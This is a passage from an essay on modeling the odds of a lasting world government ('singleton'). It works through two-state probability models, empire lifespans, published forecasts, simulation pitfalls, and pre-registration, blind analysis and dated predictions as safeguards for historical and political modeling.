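With *p* = 0.001, the chance that a singleton forms is 63 percent within 1,000 years and more than 99 percent within 5,000. The chance approaches 100 percent over time, and a smaller *p* only delays this. If *p* were 0.00001, it would reach 63 percent after 100,000 years. A modeler who knows nothing about politics can therefore "prove" that a singleton is inevitable by assuming that *p* never falls, and that it is permanent by setting *q* to 0.

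If *q* is positive, singletons still form, but they also collapse. In the long run, the world must enter the singleton state as often as it leaves it. If *s* is the share of time under a singleton, then

(1 − s) × p = s × q, so s = p / (p + q)

### Borrowing a lifespan from empires

One way to choose *q* is to use the durations of past empires. The median for the 78 large polities that Taagepera measured was 130 years. If half of all singletons lasted that long, then

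(1 − q)¹³⁰ = 0.5, so q ≈ 0.0053

s = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0053) ≈ 16%

On average, the world would be divided for 1,000 years and then under a singleton for 188 years. The average duration of a singleton exceeds the median because a few would last very long. In ten thousand years, about eight singletons would form and fall. With *q* = 0, a single permanent singleton would almost certainly have ruled the world for thousands of years by then.

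The 16 percent figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because the value of *p* is invented and the value of *q* comes from polities that were not singletons.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk fits the empires fairly well. It predicts that about 16 of 78 polities would last at least 300 years and about 5 would last at least 500. Taagepera counts 16 that lasted 300 years or more and names five that lasted about 500 or more, counting the Parthian and Sassanid empires in Iran as one polity that lasted 700 years. The comparison is rough, since his 16 may include surviving polities such as Russia, which are not among the 78.

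These durations arguably apply to a technologically advanced singleton too. The median duration didn't change in 5,000 years, although rulers acquired relay stations, printing and the telegraph. Anyone who expects the next invention to make governments last much longer should explain why the earlier ones didn't. A singleton run by people would also share some of the internal weaknesses of empires, such as disputes over succession and provincial governors who want to rule for themselves.

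However, many empires fell to outside enemies, which a singleton wouldn't have, and better surveillance or AI might remove some of the internal weaknesses. These differences suggest a lower *q*, perhaps much lower.

Taagepera's cutoff, which counts an empire as lasting until it falls below half its peak area, creates a bias in the other direction. An empire that lost a third of its land to rebels would still count as lasting, but a singleton would end as soon as it could no longer defeat the rebels.

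He also found that polities that expanded slowly tended to last somewhat longer. His average relationship is D = 25√R, where D is the duration in years and R is the number of years a polity took to grow from 20 to 80 percent of its maximum size. By this formula, a polity that took 25 years to grow would last 125 years, and one that took 100 years would last 250. Using these durations as medians in the two-state model would put the world under a singleton 15 or 27 percent of the time, respectively. The correlation is weak, but it is a reason to doubt that a singleton created by a sudden conquest should have the same *q* as one created by a century of treaties.

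### Why an average rate can mislead

Nobody knows *p* or *q*, and replacing an uncertain rate with its average can change the answer greatly. Suppose a forecaster thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019. The average rate, 0.001, gives a 63 percent chance of a singleton within 1,000 years. But the low rate gives 9.5 percent and the high rate 85 percent, so the forecaster's probability should be the average of those two results, 47 percent.

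Uncertainty about *q* can have the opposite effect. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.0106, so that its average is 0.0053, the rate taken from empires. The long-run share of time under a singleton is 100 percent with the first value and 9 percent with the second. The expected share is therefore about 54 percent, rather than the 16 percent given by the average rate. This figure averages two possible futures, a permanent singleton and a series of short-lived ones, and in neither does the world spend about half its time under a singleton.

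An average rate should also change as time passes. If the forecaster who was unsure about *p* waits 1,000 years and no singleton forms, the low rate becomes about 86 percent likely. The average yearly chance then falls from 0.1 percent to less than 0.04 percent, only because the forecaster has learned more.

Singletons may also differ from one another. Suppose each new singleton has a 90% chance of having the lifespan of an empire and a 10% chance of being permanent. Then a permanent singleton will eventually form with probability 1, after an average of about 11,700 years. A modeler who gave every singleton the same average *q* would miss this result.

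### What a crude model is good for

Even if a model with two numbers seems too simple to tell us anything about world politics, a defender can argue that its simplicity makes its assumptions easy to see. Cusack and Stoll defend computer simulation in a similar way. They argue that much of the disagreement about Realpolitik, the view that states act to gain power and security, comes from its vague concepts, and that a simulation built on those concepts can be valuable for investigating them.

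"A world government would be stable" is vague in the same way. It could mean that the government would last for a century or forever, so two people could agree with the sentence while expecting very different futures. They would discover their disagreement if each had to choose a value of *q*. The algebra also shows which disagreements matter. If *q* is 0, for instance, whether *p* is 0.001 or 0.002 affects only when a singleton forms, because one eventually forms either way.

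This defense supports using the model to compare assumptions, but not quoting 16 percent as a discovery about the future, the kind of use Pfleiderer criticizes.

### Assadi's three conditions

Published arguments often state such assumptions in words rather than in a formal model, which makes them harder to notice. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks whether the world will have an "evolutionary future," in which competition leads to an outcome almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over it, even though early farmers were less healthy. Digital minds that copy and modify themselves might similarly lose every trait that doesn't help them compete.

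Assadi considers three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are harmful but give an advantage. Without one, states might still achieve strong multilateral coordination. He gives the small-scale example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots, moved one spot over each day and enforced the rotation themselves. Finally, a strong defensive advantage would let groups ignore their competitors, as the sea once protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands. From these conditions he derives a lower bound:

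P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if neither of the others)

Someone who gives each factor a probability of 50 percent gets a bound of 12.5 percent, though Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure. He argues that people can dismiss the possibility only if they are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. A forecaster would have to be 99 percent sure of this to bring the bound down to 1 percent.

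The bound depends on the premise that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. Assadi presents this as a view that readers may accept or reject. Let *r* be the probability that a world without any of the conditions still develops as people would have chosen. The product must then be multiplied by 1 − *r*, so Assadi's version amounts to setting *r* at 0. If *r* were 50 percent, the bound in the example would fall to about 6 percent.

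Assadi offers some evidence that competition can be weak. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks it is generally safer and would make them more competitive. Constitutions and religious practices also last for centuries without any obvious advantage. He suspects that competition won't stay weak, because income per person can't grow forever if resources are limited, and competition will have more time to eliminate disadvantageous practices if technology stops changing. A reader who doubts these claims can reject the premise without being confident about world government, coordination or defense.

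How long a world government would last also matters. Assadi points out that even one that survived for a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the Earth's habitable future. His inequality still holds if a world government collapses, because it gives only a lower bound, but that bound may then be much too low. Suppose a world government has a 60 percent chance of forming and the other two factors are 50 percent each, which makes the bound 10 percent. If half of all world governments later collapse, the chance of having no *lasting* one is 70 percent, and the bound rises to 17.5 percent if the other factors stay the same.

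He gives reasons to expect the government to last if artificial general intelligence (AI that could do almost all human work better or more cheaply) helps run it. Such systems could preserve their goals with digital error correction, and people might reset them if their goals drifted. He is less sure that technology would help states trust one another. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked harmless but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon, which would have let a country take credit for destroying warheads it had kept.

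### Three schools and one conclusion

Assadi leaves the probability of a world government open, but Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that global unification is likely. Their working paper for the Institute for Futures Studies is about human extinction. Toby Ord has estimated a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk were the same in every century, the chance would reach 84 percent over a thousand years. Jebari and Adler think a "world system of governance" would greatly reduce the danger by preventing wars between great powers, ending their arms races and helping states cooperate.

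Jebari and Adler support their forecast with three schools of international relations: realism, liberalism and constructivism, which is Wendt's school. Realists hold that states without a common authority must put their own security first, while liberals emphasize trade, international institutions and democracy. According to Jebari and Adler, prominent theories from all three schools predict unification but differ greatly on the outcome.

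| Theory | What drives unification | Result | Is the result a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, in Burnham's version | Nuclear weapons | A world empire that controls them all | Yes, if no one can challenge it |
| Realism, in Daniel Deudney's version | Nuclear weapons | States restrain each other's weapons through several separate authorities | Only if together they can stop every challenger |
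| Constructivism, in Wendt's version | The struggle for recognition | A world state | Yes, if no one can challenge it |
| Liberalism | Trade, institutions and democracy | A union of states like the European Union | No, if members can leave and rearm |

Jebari and Adler count all of these results as a world system of governance, which is reasonable if each would reduce the risk of extinction. But this broad category makes their conclusion easier to reach, and the conclusion doesn't support the singleton hypothesis, because the category includes arrangements like Deudney's, which he designed to prevent power from being concentrated in one central body.

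Jebari and Adler's conclusion also depends on which members of each school they follow. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argues that states seeking to preserve their independence won't submit to institutions that powerful rivals use as tools. Jebari and Adler note briefly that liberals dispute this. They do answer his claim that oceans make global conquest impractical, arguing that satellites, drones, nuclear-powered fleets and cyberattacks let states project power much farther than the British Empire could. They may be right about conquest, but their argument doesn't show that states would unite peacefully.

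Three separate lines of evidence for unification would be stronger together than any one alone, but whether the schools provide such evidence depends on how they are related. Suppose each describes a different process with a 30 percent chance of uniting the world by some date. If the processes operate independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If instead the schools are rival explanations, only one of which is correct, and unification has a 30 percent chance whichever it is, the total chance is 30 percent. If Mearsheimer's theory is a fourth possibility, equally likely and with no chance of unification, the total falls to 22.5 percent.

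The truth probably lies between these extremes. Trade and the fear of nuclear war can both push states together, so the schools aren't completely incompatible. But Jebari and Adler say that Wendt's argument relies partly on the realist argument about weapons, so an error about weapons would weaken both. Realists and liberals also disagree about whether institutions can change what states want. The theorists' agreement would be stronger evidence for future unification if Jebari and Adler had chosen them at random than if they looked for theorists who predicted it.

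The date is the least supported part of the argument. Jebari and Adler expect unification within a few centuries, citing the growth of international institutions and of trade, which rose from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. The trade trend can't give a date without a level of trade at which states unite. A straight line through these figures reaches 100 percent around 2071, but that level has no special significance, because the measure adds imports to exports and can exceed 100 percent.

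On durability, they report that several of the theorists expect their own version to be stable. The argument depends on this, because a short-lived system would do little to reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose a world system removed all risk while it existed but was in place for only 16 percent of the next thousand years. At Ord's rate, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 84 percent to 78 percent.

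### Changing the structure of a model

Before writing any code, a modeler should write down every assumption, even the obvious ones, and the reason for each. For the two-state model, the list would include constant rates, a sharp line between a divided and a united world, and the survival of humanity. Making the equation easier to solve is an acceptable reason, and stating it helps readers see which assumptions to check.

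Modelers often vary *p* and *q* but keep the same equations. They should also vary the structure, as in this table, where a singleton never ends once it has formed.

| Assumption about formation | Chance of a singleton within 100 years | Chance that one ever forms |
|---|---:|---:|
| The yearly chance is always 0.001 | 9.5% | 100% |
| The yearly chance starts at 0.001 and halves every 500 years | 8.9% | 51% |
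| The yearly chance is always 0.001, but humanity may go extinct first | 8.7% | 35% |

The last row treats Ord's one in six per century as a constant risk of extinction. A century of observations could hardly distinguish these models, yet a singleton is inevitable in some of them and not in others.

Ecologists call a model structurally sensitive when replacing one of its functions with a very similar one greatly changes the result. *Bifurcation analysis of the predator-prey model with the Allee effect* (2021) examines predators that struggle to increase when they are few. Several curves could describe this difficulty, and even when two curves differed by less than 5 percent, it was very uncertain how the populations would behave. *Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models* (2022) finds the same problem in another model when researchers change the curve relating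 how much predators eat to how common prey is. Modelers of a future world order can't observe a singleton as ecologists observe animals, so they have even less evidence for choosing one curve over another.

Modelers should also look for the smallest change that reverses their conclusion. In the two-state model with *p* = 0.001, the world spends most of its time divided unless *q* is below 0.001. At *q* = 0.001, a world government has a median lifespan of about 690 years, more than five times the median for empires. Of the polities Taagepera names, only the Parthian-Sassanid one and possibly Elam, an ancient state in what is now Iran, lasted that long. Readers can ask whether surveillance or AI could make a government last five times as long as a typical empire, which is a clearer question than whether 16 percent is right.

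### When several models agree

If several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result may not depend on any one simplification. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins recommended looking for this kind of agreement, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers call the method robustness analysis. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that the idea lacked a proper definition (Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

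Much of the later debate is about the word "independent." The philosopher Margherita Harris argued in 2021 that one well-known condition for independence is implausible. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* defends the method against her but concedes that a result isn't necessarily true just because a set of models entails it. Ten models of a singleton might use different maps, weapons and populations, but if *q* is 0 in all of them, their shared result that the singleton is permanent adds no evidence that it would be.

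People who expect opposite results can help to prevent this bias by building rival models. One team could look for plausible rules under which a singleton forms and lasts, and another for plausible rules under which the world stays divided. Each team should then list the assumptions it rejects in the other's model, and both should rerun the models with those assumptions swapped. If swapping one assumption also swaps the conclusions, the teams have found the source of their disagreement.

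The Strategist's *Modelling the Trump effect* describes a simulation of states by Dmitry Brizhinev, Nathan Ryan and Roger Bradbury that shows how much such a rule can matter. When the states competed, a very rich and long-lived hegemon emerged, with a few middle powers and many weak, short-lived states. Under different rules, there were more middle powers, even the weakest states became richer, and the hegemons were wealthier while they lasted. Someone who saw only the competitive version might conclude that long domination by one power is natural.

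### Adjusting a simulation until it works

A modeler can rerun a simulation thousands of times with little effort, which makes it easy to keep changing the simulation until it gives the desired answer. To demonstrate this problem in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease. They expected it to perform no better than the elastic net, a standard method.

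They first ran a simulation according to a plan they had published in advance. As expected, the new method and the elastic net performed almost identically. They then changed how the simulation generated artificial patients until they found conditions in which the new method beat some competitors. It still had little or no advantage over the elastic net, so they removed the elastic net from the comparison. Finally, they reported only the conditions that favored their method, which made it look like an improvement. Each change had a plausible excuse, such as the need to keep an article short.

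Pawel and colleagues list many other questionable practices, including changing a study's goal after seeing the results, tuning one's own method more carefully than its competitors, and choosing a convenient random seed, the number a computer starts from when it generates random events. Suppose a modeler runs the two-state model 20 times, far enough into the future that each run has a 16 percent chance of ending under a singleton. About 9 percent of seeds will produce a singleton in at least 30 percent of the runs (six of 20). A modeler who tries ten seeds has about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one such seed. Running the simulation thousands of times and reporting the margin of error would remove most of this problem.

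Their demonstration was about comparisons of statistical methods, not forecasts about world politics. They don't claim that many researchers cheat, since honest researchers can do the same things without noticing.

Pawel and colleagues recommend sharing code, reporting every change to the plan, and looking for conditions in which a favored method fails. They also suggest hiding the labels during the analysis. In a study of singletons, the modeler's colleague could rename the outcomes "A" and "B." The modeler could then fix errors in the code without knowing which fix made singletons last longer. Registering the plan is another safeguard, though Pawel and colleagues admit that a researcher could run the simulations first and write the plan afterward.

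### Testing a model on withheld periods

A model can fit the past well because the modeler adjusted it to do so. As with the extrapolated curves, the modeler can check for this by fitting the model to one part of the historical record and testing how well it predicts another. The modeler should choose the dividing date by a rule.

In this test, a value of *q* fitted to polities that ended before 600 CE should predict the durations of later ones fairly well, since Taagepera found no trend in durations. A good prediction would support using that value for empires, but not for a singleton. The modeler can't test *p* directly, because no singleton has ever formed, but can test whether the same rules predict which regions became united.

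Withholding a region from the data used to fit a model can be as informative as withholding a period. Bennett's *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories* discusses using simulations to investigate why no second Roman Empire arose in Europe after 476, while vast empires repeatedly arose in China. Suppose a model fitted only to China gives a divided region a 0.5 percent chance of unification each year. It would then give Europe less than a 0.1 percent chance of staying divided for the 1,500 years after 476. Europe did stay divided, so the model must be missing something that differs between the two regions, such as geography or the threat from nomads.

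The modeler might then add mountains to the simulation and find that it predicts both histories correctly. But Europe can no longer test the model, because the modeler used it to choose the new rule. The revised model has to be tested on another region, such as India or the Near East. Even then, a modeler who already knows that region's history may have picked mountains because they give the right answer there.

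## Pre-registration when the history is already known

Researchers pre-register a study by publishing a dated record of its hypotheses and methods before they see the results, which limits their freedom to adjust the study later. Pre-registration works best for an experiment that hasn't happened yet. Someone who studies Qin or Rome already knows what happened, so a registered plan for historical research needs extra safeguards and still provides weaker evidence than one for a new experiment.

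### Three kinds of commitment

A pre-registration can be as short as one hypothesis with a date. A pre-analysis plan sets out exactly which data, measures and statistical methods the researcher will use, and it limits bias most when it is public. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers judge the plan, and the editors agree to publish the study whatever the results. The Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research* warns that people sometimes confuse registered reports with ordinary pre-registration.

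| Commitment | What it adds | Bias it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | A public date for the hypothesis | Presenting an afterthought as a prediction |
| Pre-analysis plan | Exact data, measures and methods | Choosing the analysis that gives a preferred result |
| Registered report | Review and acceptance before the results exist | Journals' preference for positive results |

None of these corrects a biased source, a poor theory, or an assumption that everyone shares. A researcher could follow a perfect plan for analyzing Sima Qian's history and still get a result that reflects what a Han official thought of Qin. If the author, reviewers and editor all believe that historical atlases show the land a ruler really controlled, nobody will ask for a test of that belief.

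A vague plan also limits researchers very little. "Large states will grow as communication improves" leaves open what counts as large, how to measure communication and how long to wait. Nosek, Beck and colleagues, in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, observe that researchers usually begin with only "a general sense" of their method, and that turning this into exact decisions takes practice. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared registrations written on two standard forms and found that the more detailed form restricted researchers' choices better.

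### Does registration change what researchers find?

Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8 percent) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so investigators might have been able to claim success in almost half of them if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterward.

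In this sample, registration and date coincide perfectly, so we can't tell which mattered. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, since early and late trials were about equally likely to compare a drug with a placebo. But ordinary medical care had also improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow causal inferences. For new cancer drugs, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials were as likely as unregistered ones to favor the drug.

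*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles in psychology. The results supported it in 96 percent of the ordinary articles but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Such a gap could arise because journals reject negative results or because researchers keep analyzing until they get a positive one. However, many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and people often repeat a study because they doubt it, so part of the gap may come from hypotheses that were less likely to be true.

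Ordinary pre-registration, without a journal's promise to publish, seems to make less difference. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, presented by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues at a 2025 congress on peer review, compared each of 193 registered studies with a similar unregistered one. In both groups, a little under 70 percent of the results were positive, and effect sizes did not differ significantly between the groups. The registered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants compared with 537.

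One reason may be that researchers don't follow their plans. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues compared 300 registrations with the published articles and often found unexplained differences, mainly in how researchers collected data, which statistical models they used and which data they excluded.

The psychologists in these comparisons chose for themselves whether to register, and this can create a difference where registration has no effect. Suppose that careful researchers get positive results 50 percent of the time and careless ones 90 percent, whether they register or not. There are equally many of each, but 80 percent of the careful ones register and only 20 percent of the careless ones do. The rates of positive results are then

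Registered studies: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

Unregistered studies: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%

Registration would appear to lower the rate by 24 percentage points without changing any results. Selection can also hide a real effect, for instance if researchers register mainly when they are confident of success. So the 193 matched pairs don't prove that registration is useless, because studies on the same topic can still have very different authors. To measure the effect, someone would have to randomly assign researchers to register or not.

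Researchers can also misdescribe what they registered. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had tried to replicate 16 new findings about human behavior and succeeded in 86 percent of the attempts. The researchers credited practices such as large samples and pre-registration, and said they had registered their own analyses. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the analyses of replicability had not been registered. The researchers had set out to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists study them.

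The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in the computer scientist Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), also cites the selection of measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data." The authors dispute some of the criticisms. Even with a faithful registration, they could not have shown that their practices caused the high success rate, since all four laboratories used them. Bak-Coleman and Devezer made this point in an earlier version of their critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). But the critics could check the claim about registration only because the project had made its files public.

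### Disclosing what the researcher already knows

In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a paper for a 2026 philosophy of science conference, Maziarz defines pre-registration as something researchers do before they have access to the data. Hardly any study of empires meets that standard. A historian who registers the hypothesis that fast messengers help empires grow probably knows already that Persia had fast messengers and a huge empire. The date on the plan then shows that the historian stated the hypothesis before running the statistics, but the hypothesis may still have come from what the historian knew about Persia.

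Crüwell and Evans (2021), in *Preregistration in diverse contexts*, recommend that people who reuse data disclose everything they already know about it. They see registration as a way to keep honest researchers from fooling themselves, and think other methods are needed to catch someone who writes the plan after the analysis.

| What the researcher knew before writing the plan | What the plan can still restrict |
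|---|---|
| The general history of a region | How to measure its states and analyze the numbers |
| Other people's results from the same data | Analyses that those people did not try |
| Part of the data | The analysis of the unseen part |
| All of the data and the main result | Only the choice of further checks |

The disclosure should be specific. Readers learn almost nothing from "I am familiar with ancient history." If the researcher writes "I have read Taagepera's 1978 article and know that empires became larger after the Persians adopted relay stations," readers can see that the Persian case inspired the hypothesis and so can't also be used to test it.

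### Uncoded regions and blind analysis

Nosek and colleagues suggest dividing data into two parts, exploring one freely and registering a plan before looking at the other. Historians can do this by leaving some regions uncoded at first. They develop the measures and the model on the coded regions, register the plan, and only then pay coders to collect data on the rest.

A random draw should decide which regions to withhold, because a researcher who chooses them may pick ones that are likely to fit the hypothesis. Neighboring regions should stay together in the draw. If northern Vietnam is withheld while southern China is not, the test is easier than it looks, because Chinese dynasties ruled both for about a thousand years. The researcher also needs to know little about the withheld regions. A specialist in Rome may not know which West African states were largest in 1400, and so can make a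 real prediction about them. But records from such regions may be thinner, which can make these cases less reliable.

Blind analysis hides the answer while researchers decide how to analyze the data. Suppose a data manager shuffles the figures for message speed, so that Korea gets Rome's figures and Peru gets Korea's. The analysts can still find typing errors, see how much data is missing and write their code, but any relationship between speed and the size of states is now due to chance. When they have finished, the manager restores the real order and they run the code once. Like hiding place names from coders, shuffling works best with obscure cases.

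Blinding lets analysts respond to surprises in the data, which a registered plan may not have foreseen. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023), Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues randomly assigned 120 teams to use either blinding or preregistration on the same data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and both methods took about the same time. Because the assignment was random, the teams' habits are unlikely to explain the difference. But the experiment does not show which method gave more accurate answers.

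### Plans for archives and single cases

A historian who studies one case in depth may have no statistics to plan. Tamarinde Haven and Leonie Van Grootel argue in *Preregistering Qualitative Research* (2019) that such work can still be registered, despite the objection that it is too flexible. Stating a hypothesis is only one part of registration, they argue, and researchers can also record their question, sources and starting assumptions. If they update the record whenever their ideas change, readers can follow how they reached their conclusion.

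In *Pre-registration and Results-Free Review in Observational and Qualitative Research* (2020), the political scientist Alan Jacobs also considers tests of hypotheses. Someone who knows how an event ended may not yet know what the archives contain, so they can still predict what the documents will show.

When Indian soldiers rebelled in May 1857, a telegram from Delhi warned British officers in the Punjab, who disarmed the Indian regiments there. Suppose a historian wants to know whether the telegraph was decisive or the officers would have acted in time anyway. Before consulting the archives, the historian registers a prediction that the officers will cite the telegram in their letters as the reason they disarmed the regiments. The historian also estimates a 60 percent chance of finding such letters if the telegraph was decisive and a 20 percent chance if it wasn't.

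Finding the letters would multiply the odds that the telegraph was decisive by 0.6 / 0.2, or 3. Failing to find them would halve those odds (0.4 / 0.8). Both ratios are judgments, but a historian who has published them can't decide later that failing to find the letters meant nothing.

### Building a model and testing it

Crüwell and Evans wrote their template for cognitive models, which are mathematical descriptions of how people think. They distinguish between developing a model, evaluating whether it reproduces known patterns, comparing it with other models, and applying it to measure something. The template covers application. Modelers who use it state the exact version of the model, why they chose it, how they will estimate its parameters, and which checks they will run.

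One objection to registering model development is that modelers have to keep trying things and changing their minds. *Don't Interfere with my Art* describes a dispute about this at a psychology conference in New Orleans, where some speakers suggested that exploratory model-building would gain little or nothing from registration. A modeler can accept this and still register a test later. Someone developing the two-state model of a singleton might explore twenty rules for how surveillance lowers *q*, the yearly chance of collapse, and should report all twenty. The registered test starts once the modeler has fixed one rule, the data and the result that would count as failure.

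The modeler should also register which assumptions are essential to the theory and which are only convenient. Otherwise, when the model fails, the modeler can easily blame an assumption that didn't matter. The plan should also include robustness checks because, as Crüwell and Evans point out, a modeler could otherwise run many and report only the ones that worked.

Another precaution is a parameter recovery study, in which the modeler simulates data with a known parameter and checks whether the method recovers it. Suppose polities have a constant yearly risk of collapse and a true median lifespan of 130 years. With 78 polities, the estimated median will fall between about 103 and 160 years in 95 percent of simulations. With only 8 polities, the range is about 56 to 234 years. A modeler who plans to withhold 8 polities would learn before registering anything that the test is too weak to reliably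 detect even a 50 percent increase in lifespan.

### A sample plan

The following invented plan addresses the question "Do improvements in communication increase the share of the largest state?"

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Persia grew after adopting relay stations, and European empires grew after 1600 |
| Population | 24 regions with fixed borders, in every century from 1000 BCE to 1800 CE |
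| Outcome | Share of a region's land that its largest state controls |
| Cause | Distance an official message could travel in a day on the region's fastest regular route |
| Missing data | "Unknown" never becomes "no improvement" |
| Models | One main model and 15 variants, with all results reported |
| Withheld cases | Eight regions that nobody codes until the plan is public |
| Result against the hypothesis | An effect clearly below 2 percentage points per doubling of speed |
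| Changes | A dated log, with the original analysis reported as well |

The main model is

change in share over the next century = a + b + βD + γW + error

Here *a* is the region's usual rate of change, and *b* is the effect of anything that influenced every region in that century. D is the number of times message speed doubled in the previous century, so an improvement from 60 to 240 kilometers a day counts as two doublings. W is 1 if the region acquired cavalry or firearms in that century and 0 if it didn't. The model includes W because horses carry soldiers as well as letters. If β is 3, each doubling of speed is followed by a gain of 3 percentage points for the largest state.

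The model measures speed at an earlier time than growth because growth could also cause speed, as when large states build relay stations to govern the territory they already have. The earlier measurement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a state that is already expanding may build roads and then keep expanding.

The variants come from four choices: land or population, growth over one century or two, W included or left out, and one of two treatments of missing data. Together these give 16 models, including the main one. The first treatment estimates the missing speeds from other dates and similar regions, and the second gives every missing speed the value least favorable to the hypothesis.

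The regions that include Persia and western Europe can't be among the withheld eight, because they inspired the hypothesis. The researcher draws the eight from the rest, in groups of neighboring regions, and bases the conclusion on them alone. That conclusion depends on the 95 percent confidence interval for β, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. An interval entirely above 2 supports the hypothesis, one entirely below 2 counts against it, and one that includes 2 is inconclusive. An interval from 0.5 to 6 would be inconclusive even though it excludes zero. The threshold of 2 is a judgment about which effects are large enough to matter for a forecast of a world state, and the researcher has to make it before coding starts.

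Some changes to the plan will be necessary, since a coder might discover, for example, that one of the withheld regions had no states before 500 CE. Nosek and colleagues advise researchers to depart from a plan when this improves the study, but to report every departure and, if possible, what the original plan would have shown. Each entry in the log should therefore give the date, the reason and whether the researcher had seen any results from the withheld regions. Any analysis devised after seeing those results is exploratory.

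### Registration and weak theories

Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that preregistration doesn't address the main problem. What we learn from a statistical test depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and committing to an analysis in advance won't make a poor model represent it better. They also see little reason to expect a written plan to help researchers develop better theories.

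The sample plan has this very weakness. Taagepera traced the size limit of early empires to a week's ride from the center. If messengers cover *v* kilometers a day, the largest governable area is roughly a circle with a radius of 7*v*:

largest area = π × (7v)²

At 100 kilometers a day, this is 1.5 million square kilometers, close to the early maximum of 1.4 million. According to this theory, doubling the speed quadruples the limit on a state's size, but it doesn't make any state grow. Three centuries might pass before a region had a conqueror who could use the new limit. The main model tests for growth in the next century, so it could find no effect even if Taagepera is right, and registering it would not correct this mistake. A better test would count the states in the withheld regions that exceeded their limit for a century or more. Several well-documented examples would be hard to reconcile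 with the theory.

One reply is that researchers will go on testing weak theories, so it is better to limit the damage, which *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) calls "harm reduction." Someone with a vague theory of world unification can find support for it in many ways, and a registration removes at least some of them. Another reply is that planning improves research. Lakens (2025) cites a survey with 288 responses in which researchers mainly named better planning and transparency as benefits of pre-registration, and time as the main obstacle. But these are opinions about the research process and don't show that anyone's theory improved.

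Both sides can be right about the sample plan. Szollosi and colleagues' objection is a good reason to replace the main model with the test of Taagepera's limit. That test would still require choices, such as where an empire's center was and whether a tributary kingdom belonged to it. A researcher who made those choices after seeing which empires were too big could always make the theory fit.

### Predictions with dates

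Even a careful plan can't guarantee that a known outcome did not influence the hypothesis, but a prediction about the next few years can, because its outcome is still unknown. The Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* recommends writing predictions down before a study to avoid hindsight bias, and treats this as a separate goal from specifying the analysis in advance.

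Suppose one forecaster thinks political unification is continuing and another thinks it has stopped. At the start of 2027, they register these invented probabilities.

| Event | Unification continues | Unification has stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two members of the United Nations merge by the end of 2035 | 10% | 2% |
| The United Nations has more than 193 members at the end of 2035 | 20% | 40% |
| The World Trade Organization has a working appeals court at the end of 2030 | 50% | 25% |

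If no states merge, no new members join and the court is working, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.10 and the second's is 0.24, so the first did better. To see how much this should change our minds, we compare the probabilities that each view gave to what happened, assuming that the events are independent under each view:

(0.90 / 0.98) × (0.80 / 0.60) × (0.50 / 0.25) ≈ 2.4

The results would multiply the odds that unification is continuing by 2.4. Most of this change comes from the court result. The absence of a merger barely changes the odds because both forecasters thought a merger unlikely. An actual merger would have multiplied the odds by 5. Forecasters should therefore look for near-term events for which their theories give different probabilities, even if those events seem less important than a world state.

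They also have to agree on what the words mean. After a merger, one state could hold two seats in the United Nations, just as the Soviet Union held three, and a court might have judges but no cases. The registration should name the source that will settle each question and the person who will settle it if the source is unclear.

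## Adversarial review and adversarial collaboration

Pre-registration can't correct an assumption that the researcher has never questioned. Critics who doubt the assumption are more likely to notice it, so the usefulness of a review depends on who the critics are and what they can examine.

### Five ways to organize criticism

| Method | Who criticizes | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Experts whom a journal's editor selects | Judge a paper and advise whether to publish it |
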